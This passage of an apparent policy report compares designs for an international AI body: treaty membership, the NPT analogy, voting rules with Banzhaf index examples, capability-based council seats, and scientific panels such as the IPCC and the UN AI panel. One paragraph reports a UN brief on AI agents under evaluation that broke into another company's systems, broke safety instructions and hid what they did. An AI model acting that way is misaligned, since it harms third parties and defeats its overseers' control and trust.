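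Strict inspection does not seem to stop governments from ratifying treaties they have signed. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used the same database to study states that sign a treaty but never ratify it. They found no statistically significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the gap between signing and ratifying. If anything, treaties with more mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps. Whether a treaty had two parties or many also made no difference.

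The finding is encouraging for advocates of strict inspection, but it covers only treaties that governments were willing to sign. Negotiators usually remove terms that an important state will not accept, and a state that still dislikes the text can decline to sign. States A and B in the illustration would therefore be missing from the figures for a treaty at level 8.

### Two classes of member

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 attracted nearly every country by giving its members unequal duties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to help others obtain nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarming.

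All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, so that the IAEA can check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The five don't have to accept safeguards, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

This division has caused resentment ever since. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Many states inside the treaty grew tired of waiting for disarmament and in 2017 negotiated a separate one that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. The ban has 95 signatories, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. No country that has nuclear weapons has signed it.

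Despite this resentment, North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons had no plans to build any, and the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not build them either. An unequal treaty can evidently last for decades if its weaker members still prefer it to having no treaty.

An AI treaty would copy the NPT's division if it let today's leading states keep developing frontier models and required everyone else to stop. This division would be much harder to maintain. The NPT counts only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no country can newly qualify, but a country could reach this year's AI frontier next year with better chips and methods. Many governments also want advanced AI for their economies, so they would give up more by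 promising never to build it than by renouncing a bomb they did not want.

Negotiators could avoid dividing states into legal classes by applying the same threshold to everyone. Under the hypothetical rule in Section 1, any government would have to give notice of a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most countries would never have anything to report, and nearly all the work would fall on the states with the most compute. Under the NPT, by contrast, the states without nuclear weapons accept most of the inspection. This difference may be why the strongest AI powers would resist a uniform threshold.

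### Consent, relocation and speed

Supporters of universal membership argue that a country is more likely to respect rules it helped write. Koremenos and colleagues add that states left outside may evade or undermine the rules. WAICO gives its members a voice but requires little of them.

Companies make the problem of outsiders worse because they can move to a country with laxer rules, which an army cannot do, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. They mention that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of firms asked for a delay to the EU's AI Act in 2025. These cases are not quite relocation, since refusing to sell a product in Europe is much easier than moving a data centre out of it.

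A developer that wanted to escape inspection would need a place with enough chips and electricity for a large training run, and few countries could offer that at short notice. A body could therefore leave such developers few places to go by including the countries that have large data centres or could soon build them, without waiting for all 193 UN members. Gilligan similarly argues that an agreement to clean up pollution in the Black Sea needs only the countries on its shores.

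That argument addresses relocation, but not whether countries outside the agreement consent to the risk. A powerful AI system could harm people in countries with no large data centres, so their governments would want a say in how much risk others may take. Members of a small inspection agreement could report to a wider forum, where those governments could question them but would still have no vote on the agreement's rules.

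The main advantage of a small group is speed. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several have not ratified. The campaign against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, went faster by proceeding without reluctant states. According to Wan, Tefera and colleagues, a group of governments became frustrated with UN talks in which any country could block a decision, and in 2007 began separate negotiations with an agreed goal, a two-year deadline and the option of voting. The resulting ban has 111 member states by the team's count.

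The United States, Russia and China did not join the ban on cluster munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have since used them openly. Wan, Tefera and colleagues believe that the ban has still damaged the reputation of countries that use these weapons, and they recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. This approach suits a rule that spreads through public disapproval, but it would do much less for inspections of frontier AI, because countries outside the agreement would not have to let inspectors in.

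### What states get for joining

Founders can also try to change which states are willing to join. The NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Koremenos and colleagues call this a side payment, a benefit on one issue in return for a concession on another. Wasil and colleagues found the same practice at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which helps its members use chemistry for peaceful purposes. They suggest an AI agreement could share safe and useful applications of AI.

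Such an offer would appeal most to countries that lack compute and trained staff. A body could give them time on its members' computers, training for their officials or access to models adapted to local languages.

The nuclear case also shows the risk of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI body could reduce that risk by letting members use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the model file. The developer could then cut off a member that misused the model, but members might dislike depending on a foreign company that could also cut them off for other reasons.

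Benefits persuade states to join only if outsiders cannot get them. Gilligan distinguishes between benefits that members can withhold from outsiders and benefits that they cannot. If the main AI powers stopped dangerous training runs, every country would be safer, including those that had refused to join. Members can withhold chips, cloud computing and technical help, so these make better incentives. The Montreal Protocol withheld a benefit in this way by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

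The theory of costly entry implies that generous benefits make joining a weaker sign of commitment. A state that accepts inspection at its own expense shows that it takes the agreement seriously, while one that joins for free computing time may only want the computing time. A body could release benefits in stages, after a member has declared its data centres and inspectors have checked the declaration.

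The leading AI powers are much harder to attract because they already have the chips and the models. But they lack reliable knowledge of what their rivals are doing, so an offer to inspect those rivals might persuade them to join. A group of willing states cannot make that offer unless at least two of the rivals agree to join at the same time.

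## How should votes be counted?

The United States and China will belong to the same AI body only if each can tolerate the votes it might lose there. How often a member loses depends on the voting rule. Deciding by bare majority lets the body act, but gives states that expect to be outvoted a reason to stay out. Joining is safe if every member has a veto, but the body may then achieve very little.

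### Equal votes, consensus and vetoes

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, and important questions need two-thirds. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. States with roughly 8 per cent of the world's population could supply a two-thirds majority. Large states accept this mainly because most Assembly resolutions do not bind them. The United States, for example, lost the vote on the AI panel but did not have to do anything as a result. WAICO's Council also gives each member one vote.

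Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. Consensus is slightly easier to reach than a unanimous vote, because a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. But a single member can still block a proposal. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, decides by consensus. In 1996 India blocked it from adopting the nuclear test-ban treaty, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The conference has not produced a treaty since then.

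Many bodies try for consensus first and vote only if they can't reach it. The voting rule still matters, because a member that knows it would lose a vote has a good reason to settle.

A veto lets only some members block a decision. The UN Security Council has 15 members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. In return for the veto, the five accepted a body that can impose sanctions binding on every UN member. If an AI agreement relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto any action against itself or a friendly state.

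### Votes by financial share

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives each member a number of votes that depends mainly on how much money the member commits. The IMF calls this commitment a quota, but in the study of voting a quota is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass.

At the International Monetary Fund, most daily decisions, such as approving a loan, need 50 per cent of the votes, and major policy decisions need 85 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the American share at 16.49 per cent. The other 190 members together hold 83.51 per cent, so no major decision can pass without the United States. No other country can block one alone. Members raised the threshold for major decisions from 80 to 85 per cent in 1978, when the American share had fallen to about 20 per cent.

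The IMF's votes also show that a formula can lag far behind changes in the world economy. China produced 3.6 per cent of the world's output in 2000 and 17.7 per cent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but it still has only about 6 per cent of IMF votes. Many observers think frustration over its share of votes helped persuade China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes there, enough to veto the bank's biggest decisions, which need three-quarters of the votes.

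Redistributing votes is slow because the members that would lose voting power must agree to it. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved an increase in members' financial commitments that would leave the balance of votes much the same. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the increase still lacked the approval it needs from the United States Congress, although the Treasury supported it. That change would preserve the American veto and has still been delayed for more than two years, so one that removed the veto would probably take far longer. The ranking of the leading AI countries could change in that time.

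### Weight is not the same as power

A member's share of the influence can differ from its share of the votes. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf examined the county board of Nassau, New York, where six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needed 58. Support from two of the three largest members was both necessary and sufficient to pass a proposal, so the member with 21 votes could never change a result.

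The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote changes the result. A member is critical to a group with enough votes to win if the group would lose without that member. Each member's index is the number of possible winning groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Suppose an AI body has four members, W, X, Y and Z, with 45, 35, 12 and 8 votes. The table lists every group that can win when a proposal needs 51 votes, and shows whether each group can still win when a proposal needs 67.

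| Group | Votes | Critical members, quota 51 | Critical members, quota 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 80 | W, X | W, X |
| W, Y | 57 | W, Y | Group loses |
| W, Z | 53 | W, Z | Group loses |
| W, X, Y | 92 | W | W, X |
| W, X, Z | 88 | W | W, X |
| W, Y, Z | 65 | W | Group loses |
| X, Y, Z | 55 | X, Y, Z | Group loses |
| W, X, Y, Z | 100 | None | W, X |

At a quota of 51, W is critical six times and X, Y and Z twice each, out of 12 in total. W therefore has half the power, and the others have a sixth each. X has more than four times as many votes as Z but no more power.

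At a quota of 67, only four groups can win, and all of them include both W and X. W and X are each critical in all four, so each has half the power. Y and Z together hold a fifth of the votes but have no power, because their votes never change the outcome.

Small changes in the quota can matter more than long arguments about weights. At a quota of 65, W, Y and Z can win without X, so the four shares of power become 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent, quite close to the shares of votes. At 93, every member must agree, so each has a quarter of the power.

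*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes a similar case at the IMF, where a proposed reform would have reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their power on the Banzhaf index. It also reports a finding by the economist Dennis Leech that American power is much greater than the American share of votes, but falls steeply as the share of votes needed to pass a decision rises. The 85 per cent rule lets the United States block decisions it dislikes, but makes it much harder for the country to pass the ones it wants.

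The index treats every group as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some members are rivals. If W and X never vote together, nothing can pass at a quota of 67. At 51, W needs either Y or Z, while X needs both, so the two small members would decide every dispute and W would have the advantage. Founders of an AI body should calculate the index but also check which groups are politically possible.

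### Two majorities at once

A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses one when its council cannot reach consensus. A proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries, and its supporters must have contributed 60 per cent of the money. Neither donors nor recipients can decide alone, because there are too few donors and the recipients contribute too little.

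The Montreal Protocol's members can vote to speed up cuts in the chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds even those who voted against it. Under the original 1987 rule, a proposal needed two-thirds of the members voting, and those members had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the chemicals. Developing countries used little of the chemicals, so the consumption requirement gave them little protection. In 1990 members agreed to keep the two-thirds threshold but replace the consumption requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the others. Members have so far made these decisions by consensus.

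An AI body could require each proposal to win support from a minimum number of states that together hold a minimum share of compute. The five invented states in Section 3, A to E, hold 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the world's frontier compute. Suppose a proposal needs three of the five states and 60 per cent of the compute. A and B hold 80 per cent between them but still need a third state. C, D and E meet the requirement for three states but hold only 20 per cent of the compute. A can veto any proposal because the other four states hold only 50 per cent, but B cannot because the others hold 70 per cent.

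If the founders raise the compute threshold to 75 per cent, B has a veto too. B's negotiators would probably care more about this 15-point increase than about the principle of a double majority.

Counting votes by groups of states requires agreement on which states belong in each group. China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all count as developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, although each is a serious competitor in AI. Groups based on political alignment would be even harder to agree on. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted to divide the IAEA's Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but failed. An AI body that tried this would have to decide which group Kenya belongs in, since it is a member of both WAICO and the network of testing institutes.

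### Seats for the most advanced

A body can also use capability to decide who sits on its council, then give each council member an equal vote. All IAEA members attend its General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Each governor has one vote, and the Board decides most questions by simple majority.

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten countries it considers "most advanced" in nuclear technology. A country's output of raw materials such as uranium counts towards this. If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. This normally adds one seat each for Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, bringing the designated seats to 13.

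The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members by region for two-year terms, choosing 11 each September. The 11 elected in 2026 include Angola, Honduras and New Zealand, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). Most elected members must step down for at least a term before they can return to the same kind of seat. Designated members serve for a year, but the Board can choose them again any number of times.

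The Statute does not define "most advanced". According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board, Egypt asked during drafting that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy prove it. Forty years later, a group of experts tried to make such proof possible with a list of measures, including the number of power reactors, the output of enriched uranium, research spending, patents and researchers with doctorates (IAEA, *Article VI of the Statute*, 1997). Members broadly accepted the list but could not agree how much each item should count. They also disagreed over whether to include money paid to the IAEA and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

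In 1988, an earlier working group tested six criteria for sharing out the seats: the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw materials, and financial contributions. It reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". Designation still depends on governments' judgement, which a fixed formula would limit.

The IAEA's Board grew from 23 seats in 1957 to 35 in 1984, when China joined. Governments agreed to China's seat without discussion, and China took it at once, although the amendment to the Statute did not enter into force until 1990. By 1984, African and Asian countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. The General Conference approved a Board of 43 in 1999, but two-thirds of the members must accept the change before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 had done so, and the number required had risen to 120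 because new states kept joining the IAEA.

The enlargement also requires 90 per cent of those voting to approve a list that assigns every member to a region. Arab governments had objected to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, and members have yet to agree on a list. Mayhew counts 12 members that belong to no region and therefore cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan was in that position for about three decades before the Far East group admitted it in 2025. An AI body could avoid some of these problems by assigning states to regions in its founding treaty and fixing a date for reviewing the seats.

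Three other technical bodies reserve council seats for the countries most involved in the relevant industry: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

| Council | Seats | Seats linked to capability or activity | Who fills those seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | 13 for the most advanced in nuclear technology | The outgoing Board |
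| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | 16 for the largest chemical industries within each region | Regional groups choose; all members elect |
| ICAO Council | 36 | 11 for the main air transport states; 12 for the largest providers of air navigation facilities | All members elect |
| IMO Council | 40 | 10 for the main providers of shipping; 10 for the largest interests in seaborne trade | All members elect |

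Seats on the chemical weapons council are allocated partly by comparing the chemical industries of countries within each region, so three of Africa's nine seats normally go to its largest chemical producers, even if they are small by European standards. Each council member has one vote. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes, except for a decision to stop a challenge inspection, which has its own voting rule.

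A seat meant for the most capable states is less secure if its holder must be elected. Russia failed to win enough votes for the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and again in 2025, but it has kept its designated seat on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI body that elected its whole council could punish a leading AI state by voting it off, but might then lose access to that state's data centres.

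### Votes for employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets standards for work, gives votes to people outside government. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, and delegates from the same country often disagree. A government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in its country. If it sends only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, which discourages governments from leaving out the unions.

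A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes, employers a quarter and workers a quarter. To adopt a treaty, governments therefore need the support of a third of the other delegates, and employers and workers together need the support of a third of the government delegates. Employers alone cannot block a treaty, because that takes more than a third of all votes. An adopted treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

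The case for giving AI companies votes under a similar rule is that they own most of the frontier models and that some have already signed the Paris Declaration alongside governments. But nearly every country has employers, while very few have a frontier developer. If every country sent a company delegate, most of the delegates would represent businesses that buy AI. If only countries with frontier developers sent one, the United States and China would gain extra votes.

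It is also unclear who would counterbalance the companies. Unions can represent workers, but no organisation has a comparable claim to represent people whom AI might harm. Some companies are also less independent of their governments than others. Western employers in the ILO objected for years in the 1950s to Soviet delegates who called themselves employers but managed state enterprises. American delegates could make the same complaint about Chinese AI laboratories, and Chinese delegates could reply that American laboratories depend on government contracts and export licences.

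Giving companies a limited vote seems more workable. They could vote on how to format incident reports or protect trade secrets during a test, but not on limits to their own training runs or on whether they had broken a rule.

### What could AI votes be weighted by?

**Compute** is the obvious measure because it is close to what the body would govern. The United States hosts much of the world's AI computing capacity, so it would gain most, and China would probably come second. The founders would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts for the United States or for the host country. They would also have to compare old chips with new ones, and recount at least once a year, because a few large sites can change a country's share.

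Weighting votes by compute would reward countries for building more of it, which is awkward if the body exists partly to restrain a race. It would also tempt governments to overstate their compute, while a limit on training runs would tempt them to understate it. A body could reduce the incentive to lie by using one declaration to set a member's votes, its fees and the number of inspections it must accept. A government that inflated its total would then pay more and face more inspections. Some incentive would remain, since a rich state might be willing to pay for extra votes.

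Countries that supply the hardware might also claim votes. In 1977 Niger argued that it would be absurd if the regions that produced the most uranium could not be heard on the IAEA's Board. The Netherlands could argue something similar, because it makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, but it is not a UN member, so it could not easily hold a seat in a UN body.

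Weighting votes by **population** would favour India and China, which each have more than a sixth of the world's people, compared with about a twenty-fifth for the United States. Population figures change slowly and are fairly hard for governments to fake, though a census can be wrong. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that a country's votes should be proportional to the square root of its population, so that a country with 100 times as many people would have ten times as many votes. The rule reflects one citizen's chance of deciding a national vote, which falls roughly with the square root of the country's population. It would help small and medium-sized countries, but it would still give the leading AI powers far less weight than they have in practice.

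**Financial contributions** are easy to measure and help to fund inspectors, but basing votes on them would favour rich countries and any host willing to spend heavily. Members could also inflate the value of contributions in kind, for example by pricing donated computing time at the full retail rate. A cap on any one member's votes would limit these advantages. The IMF's experience suggests that the founders should also specify in writing when voting shares will change, because members with large shares will be reluctant to discuss changes later.

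**Exposure to harm** has the strongest moral appeal but is the hardest to measure. A poor country with weak computer security might suffer badly from AI-assisted attacks, while a rich one with many office workers might lose more jobs. Every government could find an expert to argue that its people were in the greatest danger, and a country might gain votes by neglecting its defences. The IMF offers a modest precedent. Its formula for financial commitments gives 15 per cent of its weight to how much a country's trade and capital flows vary, a rough guide to how likely the country is to need help. But nobody has data on harm from AI comparable to the decades of figures economists have for trade.

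### Is it fair to give more votes to the capable?

Countries without advanced technology have objected to giving more power to countries that have it since before the IAEA existed. Mayhew reports that in the 1956 negotiations, India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. In 1977 the United States argued that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography in allocating seats. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had "discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

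The objection is stronger for AI than these complaints about status suggest. Weighting votes by capability would give the states that build frontier models the largest say in how much risk everyone else must accept. Wealth they already had may also explain much of their lead.

The usual reply is that a body cannot control a technology if the technology's owners do not join. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is an example of owners joining in return for more votes. The United States could have built a system alone, but it preferred an international one and accepted limits in return for a large vote. Votes were allocated by expected use of the satellites, and the American share began at about 61 per cent. Important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. The American share fell as other countries used the system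 more.

Offering a state a privileged seat does not always persuade it to join. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, changed its rules in 1994 partly to meet American objections. The new rules guaranteed a council seat to the world's largest economy, the United States, which has still not joined.

Capability seats are easier to defend when they are a minority. The IAEA's 13 designated members cannot pass an ordinary decision on their own, since a majority of the full Board is 18, but they can block the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority. A double majority offers similar protection, because a group of states without frontier developers could stop a proposal that the leading developers favoured, although the group could not make those developers accept a stricter limit.

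### Votes on policy and votes on facts

Members can reasonably vote on how large a training run may be, who pays for inspections and what happens to a state that breaks a rule, because these are choices about risk, cost and fairness. How many operations a data centre performed last month is a question of fact, and a majority can get it wrong.

The IAEA partly separates fact-finding from judgment. Its staff measure and report, and its Board decides whether the results amount to non-compliance. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The count does not show whether a government that abstained doubted the evidence, or accepted it and feared the consequences. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* describes a 2026 resolution that reported Iran to the Security Council.

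An AI body could narrow this gap by voting on the standard of proof before any case arises. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and inspectors estimate a 90 per cent chance that a particular run exceeded it. If members had already agreed to demand an explanation at 80 per cent and declare a breach at 95 per cent, the body would demand an explanation, and members could not vote the estimate down because it didn't suit them. Governments could still dispute the inspectors' method, but they would have to do so openly.

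Votes can influence findings indirectly, through the people who produce them. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Chinese officials pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in one of the bank's main publications. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. But the Board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, and votes on the budget. If all 35 governors take part, 12 can block a budget that would pay for inspections, without disputing the inspectors' findings.

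## How can scientific findings be trusted by governments that distrust each other?

Governments that disagree about how to limit AI may still need to agree on facts, such as whether a new model can help an amateur hack into a power grid. A government is unlikely to trust a rival's findings. Instead, an international panel can review the evidence for all the governments, or laboratories in several countries can run the same test and compare results. Neither method needs inspectors, but both depend heavily on what AI companies choose to reveal.

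### What makes advice usable

Cash and colleagues argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that science is more likely to influence decisions when it is salient, credible and legitimate. *From regional climate models to usable information* borrows these terms. It defines salient information as relevant to the people who need it and helpful for making good decisions, credible information as meeting scientific standards, and legitimate information as coming from a fair process that takes different interests into account. Legitimacy here concerns how experts produce their advice and is distinct from a body's political legitimacy, which concerns its right to decide.

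Scientific advice needs enough rigor, relevance and legitimacy. Ministers will not read a careful report that answers none of the questions they face, and an excellent report by scientists from a single country may not persuade that country's rivals.

Strengthening one quality can weaken another. A panel that reports within weeks of an accident will be relevant, but its members will have had little time to check the evidence. Recruiting from every region makes the process fairer, but may leave fewer seats for specialists in frontier models.

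The negotiators of the UN panel faced a similar tension over how far to involve governments. Three existing panels divide the work between scientists and governments in different ways.

| Panel | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the final wording | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An elected bureau, mainly from government nominations | Scientists and governments together | Approve the summary sentence by sentence |
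| UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints | The 40 members | Question the co-chairs; change or end the mandate |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and the report's staff recruit writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair and the experts | Comment through their advisers |

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

IPCC scientists write chapters that run to thousands of pages, and a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet the scientists, usually for a week or more, and agree on every sentence of the summary by consensus. The governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them. They can soften or delete a finding in the summary, but they cannot insert one that the science does not support, because the scientists can reject a change that contradicts the chapters.

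Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of these summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). They found that review and approval by governments generally made the text longer, contrary to the common suspicion that governments mostly cut.

But a few cuts can matter more than many additions. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates deleted a summary's figures on emissions by country income group. Some governments feared that rivals would use the groupings against them in the talks that led to the Paris climate agreement. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. All of this material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials would read.

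In AI too, governments approving a report line by line would probably cut comparisons between countries first. The UN panel published an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. If the text had needed governments' approval, either country could have objected to that sentence, as could any country that did not want the report to show how little it had.

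A government that has publicly approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. This benefit would matter a great deal if Washington and Beijing both approved a finding about dangerous capabilities. However, an IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and even a much faster cycle would have difficulty keeping up with AI.

### The UN's forty experts

The resolution that founded the UN panel did not set the panel's rules of procedure. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke points out that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules.

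The UN General Assembly's resolution also bars UN staff from serving and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for candidates in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 of them. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

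When the General Assembly voted on the appointments, the United States and Paraguay voted against them, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee over links to a state-owned bank, but it could not vote against one person because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. A separate vote on each name would have avoided this problem, but it would also have let every government campaign against experts it disliked.

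The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the American delegate also complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some force, because the UN has published its criteria and the number of applicants, but readers cannot tell from these why the reviewers preferred one expert to another. The delegate's larger objection was that authoritarian governments might influence the panel, which more transparency would not have addressed. China, Russia and American allies all voted for the list.

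Britain also supported the appointments and urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion (United Nations).

The panel does not need approval from governments or the UN for what it writes, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. Members who want the panel to survive have some reason not to offend too many governments before then.

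### What the panel has published

The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one in person. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers subjects from jobs and child safety to the risk of losing control of AI systems. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

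On 21 September the panel released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), a brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out tasks by itself. The panel blames a lapse in basic computer security, but considers another cause more serious: current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find that uncertainty reassuring.

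A further brief, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, appeared in November and covers how countries can build up their ability to use AI. Its main finding is that a country can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. China had asked in February for capacity-building to be a core issue. Because the two briefs serve different audiences, they may help the panel keep the support of governments that care little about runaway agents.

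Briefs help, but the panel still struggles to keep up with events. The July report cited a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

The July report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel did not expect every member to endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that reporting a consensus hides the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. If 30 members thought a risk serious and 10 did not, a reader would learn more from that split than from a sentence vague enough for all 40 to accept. Tucker and colleagues also propose calibrated language,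 which the IPCC already uses. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, blames the pursuit of neutrality for another fault, that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks this will make it harder for policymakers to hold them responsible. The definition does leave these people out, but elsewhere the panel clearly states that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

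### Interests, money and staff

Outsiders will trust conflict-of-interest rules only if they can see the rules working. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members when the July report appeared. They compare three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses interests before meetings and reports, and a standing IPCC committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing declarations and giving a committee the power to require a member to stand aside.

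Publication would help with the dispute over the Russian nominee, since other governments could judge the bank connection for themselves. But it might deter some good candidates, particularly those from companies or from countries where revealing foreign connections is dangerous.

The panel has named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. It has not said how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that the donors influenced the findings, but they recommend a pooled fund so that nobody can trace a report to a particular donor's money. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

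Staff can influence a panel as well. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, which uses a version of Cash and colleagues' framework, treats WHO staff as intermediaries who help scientists reach a consensus and help officials decide whether to accept it. Oweke recalls that governments did not want the UN's digital office to have sole charge of the AI panel's staff. The head of that office still coordinates them, with help from other UN agencies. As a partial safeguard, people who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. Tucker and colleagues want a stricter separation because the office has its own policy goals.

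### The International AI Safety Report

Another group of experts had been working for more than two years when the UN panel first met. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned its review of the science on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired the review from the start. The second full edition of its report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

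More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the chair and the other experts had full discretion over the content. The writers can therefore keep a passage even if an adviser tells them it is wrong or unfair.

The 29 countries include China, India, Japan, France and the United Kingdom. The United States took part in the first edition, in January 2025, but is not among the countries behind the second. A government that nominates an adviser does not have to agree with the findings, so the list of countries is weaker evidence of agreement than IPCC approval would be. It does show that China was willing to help a project that began in Britain.

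The Safety Report has a narrower subject than the UN panel and has had more time, so it can cover the technical evidence in more depth. But it gives most developing countries no role in choosing advisers. The UN panel is more representative, and the two could reasonably divide the work.

Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel should not count as two independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, Balaraman Ravindran of India contributes to both, and the panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims. A government that distrusts one will probably distrust the other for the same reasons.

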